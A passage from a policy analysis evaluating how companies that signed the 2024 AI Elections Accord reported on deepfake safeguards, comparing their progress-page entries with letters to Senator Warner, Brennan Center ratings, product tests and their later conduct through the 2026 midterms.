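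Some of the missing figures were available elsewhere. OpenAI had published test results for its image classifier in May, and Anthropic had published figures from its election testing in June. TikTok referred readers to an online hub for information on the AI content it removed. The companies could have included such figures in their entries with little extra work.

All 14 entries also omit three basic details that the Brennan Center (2024) had requested soon after the signing: how often companies blocked users from making election content, how many people worked on the problem and which languages moderators spoke. The only spending figure is the $2 million fund that OpenAI and Microsoft set up.

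A count of removals would still be hard to interpret on its own, because a rising number could mean that more fakes were circulating or that the company had become better at finding them. It would help to know how many people saw each item before the company acted, or how many fakes the company missed but outsiders found.

### Common metrics and independent audits

The Brennan Center attributed much of the problem to the accord. Because the signatories had not agreed on metrics, their reports varied widely and often left out information outsiders would need to evaluate them. The signatories also had not included civil society groups as participants or given anyone a way to audit the claims.

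For future accords, the center proposed detailed guidance on what to report and a common fund, financed by the signatories, to pay for independent audits. A board of experts from universities and civil society would supervise the auditors. The center also wanted nonprofits and researchers to help draft such agreements. It did not consider these measures a substitute for enforceable regulation.

Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), a letter from 24 organizations, is more specific about the numbers companies should report. The organizations asked for reports before and after the November 2026 US elections. They wanted companies to report how many election-related problems they found and what they did about each, broken down by how the problem came to light, which rule it broke and its language. They also asked how many queries for voting information each service had received.

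Experience with the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation suggests that a common format helps but does not ensure complete reports. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all signed that code and report every six months on a fixed template for descriptions and data. Mündges and Park examined the first reports, from early 2023. Even excluding Twitter, which did worst, the companies left out some of the required description for 49 percent of the measures that needed one. They gave inadequate data or none for 58 percent of the measures that required figures.

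Botan and Meyer (2025), in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, studied the same four companies' reports for January to June 2024, which overlaps with the period the progress page covers. Two reviewers assessed each service and compared its claims with outside sources. They found mostly partial compliance and rated Microsoft "low" on all eight commitments they examined, though they said readers should take into account the risk profile of its services. They found no user-engagement figures in Microsoft's reporting on its media-literacy work, although Microsoft gave more such figures on the accord's page than any other company did.

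The EU reports contained some evidence, missing from the progress page, of whether labels change what people do. TikTok reported how often users decided not to share a video after seeing a warning, and Meta gave a figure for interrupted reshares. Even so, Botan and Meyer concluded that none of the companies offered full transparency or independent verification, and they called mandatory audits essential. EFCSN's *The moment of truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), a review of the second half of 2024 by a European network of fact-checkers, again found that platforms did not fully comply.

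One reason not to hold the accord's signatories to such a standard is that the agreement was voluntary and its examples were mostly optional, so a company that published no removal figures broke no promise. Another is that stricter terms might have kept some companies out. Twitter submitted a report under the EU code with many empty sections, then left the code in May 2023. Nine months later, renamed X, it signed the much looser accord.

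Companies may have good reasons to keep some information private. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their promises to the Biden administration. As in the Brennan Center's ratings, a zero could mean only that a company had disclosed nothing. They accepted that security concerns might explain some silence, and that companies may not be free to reveal what they have shared with governments. Security is a fair reason to withhold details that would help someone evade a detector, but a weaker reason to withhold the detector's overall error rate.

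The signatories' products also differed too much for every company to report the same numbers. TikTok, for example, can count the fakes it removes, but Truepic can't because it has no feed. Wang and colleagues recommended writing commitments for particular companies or types of company, and stating in advance what evidence would show that a company had kept them. Under that approach, platforms could report how many fakes they found and what they did with them. Companies that make AI generators could report blocked requests and test results, and companies that sell detectors could report error rates.

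Wang and colleagues also suggested that companies publish a transparency report six months after making a commitment. For the accord's first signatories, that would have been August 2024, about when some of them were writing their entries for the progress page. The timing was reasonable, but the companies had no shared rules for what to include.

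## How the reports compare with letters, product tests and later conduct

Companies also described their work in letters to Senator Mark Warner in 2024 and to the Brennan Center that winter. These letters help show how many "not met" ratings on the progress page reflect only an incomplete entry, but they are still the companies' own accounts. Product tests and the companies' conduct after 2024 are more independent evidence but cover fewer claims.

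### Warner's letter of May 2024

Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to 26 signatories on 14 May 2024 and gave them ten days to answer nine questions. His office's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments to Combat* (2024) described the recipients as "every signatory". Zefr was not among the 26, so it had probably not joined yet.

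Warner asked what companies were doing to attach provenance signals to AI-made media, to educate voters, and to help journalists, candidates and election officials verify what they saw. He also asked for engagement rates for the education campaigns, what detection tools companies had, and how victims of impersonation could report it. He asked platforms whether they would join a shared database of content that broke their rules. None of his nine questions was about how companies tested their own models.

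TikTok and Snap answered by the deadline, and Google answered ten days after it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Warner published 19 companies' replies on 7 August. ElevenLabs followed a day later. Microsoft's letter also covered LinkedIn and GitHub, so 22 of the 26 companies gave Warner some information, which matches the Brennan Center's figure of 85 percent. Gen, Inflection AI, NetApp and Nota gave none. Barnabi reported in *Warner disappointed with tech companies over AI misuse in election* that the companies' efforts had disappointed Warner.

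Nine companies answered Warner but never posted an entry on the progress page: Amazon, Arm, IBM, Intuit, Snap, Stability AI, Trend Micro, TrueMedia and X. Snap told him that people reviewed every political ad before it ran and any content that was reaching a large audience. It put visible watermarks on images from its own AI tools but did not try to detect whether content was AI-made. The Brennan Center gave Snap at least partial credit on all eight commitments based on this letter alone. Among the companies with entries, only Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok did as well, even with all of each company's reports combined.

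Amazon described an invisible watermark for its Titan image generator and a tool for checking it, which worked only on Titan's images. X cited its rules against misleading synthetic media, direct contacts for election officials, and Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to posts. X said it had shown notes nine billion times in 2024. It described no provenance technology or model testing and earned full credit only on response.

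### The Brennan Center's request of December 2024

In December 2024 the Brennan Center listed the reports it had already found and asked all 27 signatories what else they had done under each commitment. The center counted 12 responses. Eleven companies answered for themselves, and the twelfth is probably LinkedIn, which Microsoft mentioned in its reply.

Gen and Inflection AI submitted a report on only this one of the three occasions. NetApp and Zefr are the only signatories that never reported, and Warner had not written to Zefr.

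The correspondence published by the Brennan Center (2025) shows that companies understood its request differently. Google replied that the center already had the company's latest update on the accord, meaning the progress page. The center had asked about both the accord and the Biden administration's AI commitments, which several of the companies had also signed. Inflection AI answered only about those commitments, and Amazon did not mention elections.

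Stability AI described filters on its API, including one to block uploads of pictures of key politicians. The center noted that Stability AI did not mention enforcement for models that people download.

Some replies included figures missing from the progress page, partly because companies could by then cover the whole US campaign. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the election. In the same month, about one million ChatGPT responses directed people to the voting-information site CanIVote.org.

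OpenAI's count of blocked requests provides one of the details missing from its entry. But OpenAI did not say how many such requests got through, or how many voting questions ChatGPT answered without sending people to the site, so readers can't calculate a success rate for either the blocking or the referrals.

TikTok said that of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity rules in the third quarter of 2024, it found more than 97 percent before anyone reported them. It credited its investment in detecting and labeling AI content. But the figure is not limited to AI or elections, and it leaves out videos that TikTok never found.

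Microsoft's training figures are hard to reconcile. In its reply to Warner, Microsoft said it expected to reach nearly 1,000 people in political organizations by the US election. In its September entry, it reported more than 4,700 participants, but in January 2025 it gave a total of "over three thousand". The company may have counted different kinds of sessions.

Microsoft also told the Brennan Center that its US awareness campaign had delivered more than 30 million impressions and led to more than 20,000 visits to official election websites, or about one visit for every 1,500 impressions. The visit count is one of the few figures from any company that measures what people did after seeing its material.

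### How many gaps were failures to report

The Brennan Center gave each company a composite score for every commitment, equal to the company's best rating in any of the three reports. For the 14 companies with entries, the composites raise 20 of the 46 "not met" ratings on the progress page, seven to "met" and 13 to "partially met".

| Commitment | "Not met" on the progress page | "Not met" in the composite |
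|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | 3 | 1 |
| 2. Model assessment | 8 | 6 |
| 3. Detection | 6 | 2 |
| 4. Response | 3 | 1 |
| 5. Industry cooperation | 7 | 4 |
| 6. Transparency | 7 | 4 |
| 7. Civil society | 5 | 3 |
| 8. Public awareness | 7 | 5 |
| **Total** | **46** | **26** |

In 19 of these 20 cases, the company's reply to Warner had already earned it the better rating. That information was public before the progress page appeared in September, so the companies could have copied it into their entries. About four in ten of the page's gaps show only that a company didn't report something there, not that it had done nothing.

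The other 26 gaps are harder to explain. GitHub, Nota and LinkedIn account for 19 of them. Nota answered neither letter, and Microsoft, which replied for GitHub and LinkedIn, said little about them. Model assessment has the most remaining gaps, perhaps partly because Warner did not ask about it.

The clearest omission is one of Microsoft's most relevant rules, its ban on deceptive AI election content. The Brennan Center rated the company's entry "not met" on response because it did not discuss any policy on such content. But Microsoft had told Warner in a letter that it explicitly banned this content, and the center gave that letter full credit.

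Google's entry also left out the details of its media-literacy work, which cost it full credit on public awareness. In Google's reply to Warner, Isakowitz (2024), its vice president for government affairs in the US and Canada, gave many:

- a campaign in the EU to teach people about common manipulation tactics before they encounter them;
- support for a group of Indian publishers and fact-checkers that looked for online misinformation, including deepfakes;
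- information panels on YouTube about how to vote, which in the US now also appeared in Vietnamese and Chinese;
- €25 million for the European Media & Information Fund, which the Brennan Center's analysis mistakenly describes as a contribution to the Global Fact Check Fund.

The center raised Google's rating to "met" based on this letter, but much of the work was not new. The European fund had already financed 70 projects in 24 countries, so Google's contribution almost certainly came before the accord. When Warner asked for engagement rates, Google said how often it had shown its US election panels in 2020 and 2022 but gave no such figure for 2024.

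OpenAI's improved rating on model assessment is less convincing. Its entry did not address the subject, but it earned "met" for its January 2025 reply to the Brennan Center. The reply described a network of outside testers, work with the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, and more than 70 external experts who helped assess its GPT-4o model. OpenAI listed all this under the White House commitments and connected none of it to elections. It came closest by naming persuasion as one of four risks it tracked. Its one example from testing DALL·E 3 was about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

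The center had given Meta only partial credit for the same lack of election detail. Google's reply was more relevant. Google wrote that it continually tested which election questions its chatbot Gemini would answer, and that it tested its most advanced models for election misuse. This reply supports Google's "met" rating on model assessment better than its entry did.

The composites may overstate what companies did, because one generous rating is enough to raise a score. The Brennan Center had given Google only partial credit on public awareness for the progress page, but rated it "met" for an email that only referred back to that page. The email's rating didn't affect Google's composite because the company's letter to Warner had already earned full credit.

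### Product tests

A product test is the best check on a company's claim if it covers the same product and behavior at about the same time. In their 2026 letter to technology companies, Verified Voting and 23 other organizations cite two pieces of work from 2024 that only partly meet this standard.

An Associated Press article, last updated on 27 February 2024, reported that chatbots gave inaccurate answers about US elections. That was only 11 days after the accord was signed, so the article can't show what the companies achieved under it. Written answers were also outside the accord's scope. The article is evidence of the problem that OpenAI hoped to reduce by sending voters to official websites, but it doesn't show whether this worked.

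The other is an October 2024 report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies harmful online content, concluded that Community Notes fell short on misleading election claims. This is a closer match because X had cited the feature in its reply to Warner. X gave the number of times it had shown notes, which doesn't show how many misleading posts had none. But the report covered misleading claims in general, not only AI-made media.

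In a 2026 example from IPTC, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognize Meta's AI images. Users could therefore see an AI image from one signatory on another's platform without a label, two years after the companies agreed to work on common signals. The example doesn't contradict LinkedIn's and TikTok's earlier claims, because they had said only that they could read Content Credentials, and Meta used different metadata.

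In June 2024, Google told Warner that it had begun to limit which election questions Gemini and its search engine's AI summaries would answer, and its progress-page entry made a similar claim. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reported a quick test for the website Tech Policy Press in June 2026. Google's default search still left out AI content on election topics, but Gemini and the search engine's AI Mode now answered election questions.

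Bernard tested the behavior that Google had described, but he did so almost two years later and did not say how many questions he tried. The result suggests that Google had since dropped part of the restriction, not that its claim was false in 2024. It also does not show whether Gemini's answers were correct.

### What happened after 2024

The companies seem to have let the accord lapse after 2024. They do not appear to have published a final joint report after the September progress page. In September 2025, the AI Elections Accord page on the Munich Security Conference's website still presented the 2024 agreement and listed all 27 companies as "current signatories". In June 2026, Verified Voting and its co-signers asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord for future elections, which suggests that nobody had renewed it by then.

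One of the 27, TrueMedia, had already closed. It announced on 7 January 2025 that it would shut down its deepfake detector and release the technology as open source, and it ceased operations a week later, according to the Brennan Center. Microsoft had supplied TrueMedia with detection models, staff and data, and had cited the partnership in its entry.

Microsoft nevertheless judged the accord a success. It wrote in its *Report March 2025* (2025), filed under the EU's disinformation code, that Microsoft, LinkedIn and 25 other companies had kept working to meet the commitments. It believed this work had helped limit the impact of deceptive AI content on the EU's 2024 elections.

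The public record does not support the broad claim that the companies' measures limited the impact of AI fakes. NetApp and Zefr had reported no efforts, and few companies had published results showing whether their measures worked. The impact could also have been limited because few people made convincing fakes, or because voters did not believe them.

Some companies also moved away from practices they had described in 2024. Meta had cited its work with fact-checkers in its entry, but in January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking efforts, according to Axios' *Google won't add fact checks despite new EU law* (2025). Google told the European Commission that it would withdraw from the fact-checking commitments in the EU code, but said it would continue to invest in its SynthID watermark and in AI disclosures on YouTube. These decisions did not breach the accord, which had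 expired and had never required fact-checking, but they show that a company's progress report from one election may not describe its safeguards at the next.

### Plans for the 2026 midterms

Warner wrote to technology companies again in March 2026, before the US midterm elections. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) lists 17 recipients. Nine were signatories or their successors: Adobe, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Snap and TikTok's US company. The other eight included Reddit, Bluesky, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and Midjourney, which had not joined the accord.

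This time Warner recommended measures instead of asking questions, six for companies that make AI generators or editing software and ten for platforms. He wanted generators to attach both metadata and prominent visible watermarks, and platforms to check uploads for such signals. He also wanted platforms to keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules, which would give outsiders some of the evidence missing from the 2024 reports. As in 2024, he did not ask companies to test their models for election risks.

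Warner called voluntary efforts such as the accord and C2PA "imperfect" but said they were among the only meaningful defenses available before the midterms. He asked companies to commit publicly to his measures.

By 10 June 2026, Bernard had found election statements from four of the signatories that make AI models:

| Company | What it had published by June 2026 | What was missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
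| OpenAI | Voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, election results from the Associated Press, C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks, and a public tool for checking both | It banned large-scale campaign messaging but seemed open to other campaign uses, although its formal policy banned all political campaigning |
| Anthropic | Banners that direct users to a voting-information site, and tests of how its models respond to election misuse | Nothing on provenance, but it has no image, audio or video generators |
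| Google | SynthID on its generative products, and a tool that helps politicians find AI copies of their likeness on YouTube | No account of how it stops people from making deceptive content with Gemini or its image and video generators |
| Meta | Labels for AI-made ads, and detection of other AI content through C2PA | No safeguards described for its Meta AI assistant or Llama models |

Bernard found no new plan from Microsoft. ElevenLabs and Snap had election policies and some safeguards. xAI, whose Grok chatbot is built into X, had no clear election policy. Bernard noted that companies had made several important statements later in the year in 2024, so more could follow before the November vote.
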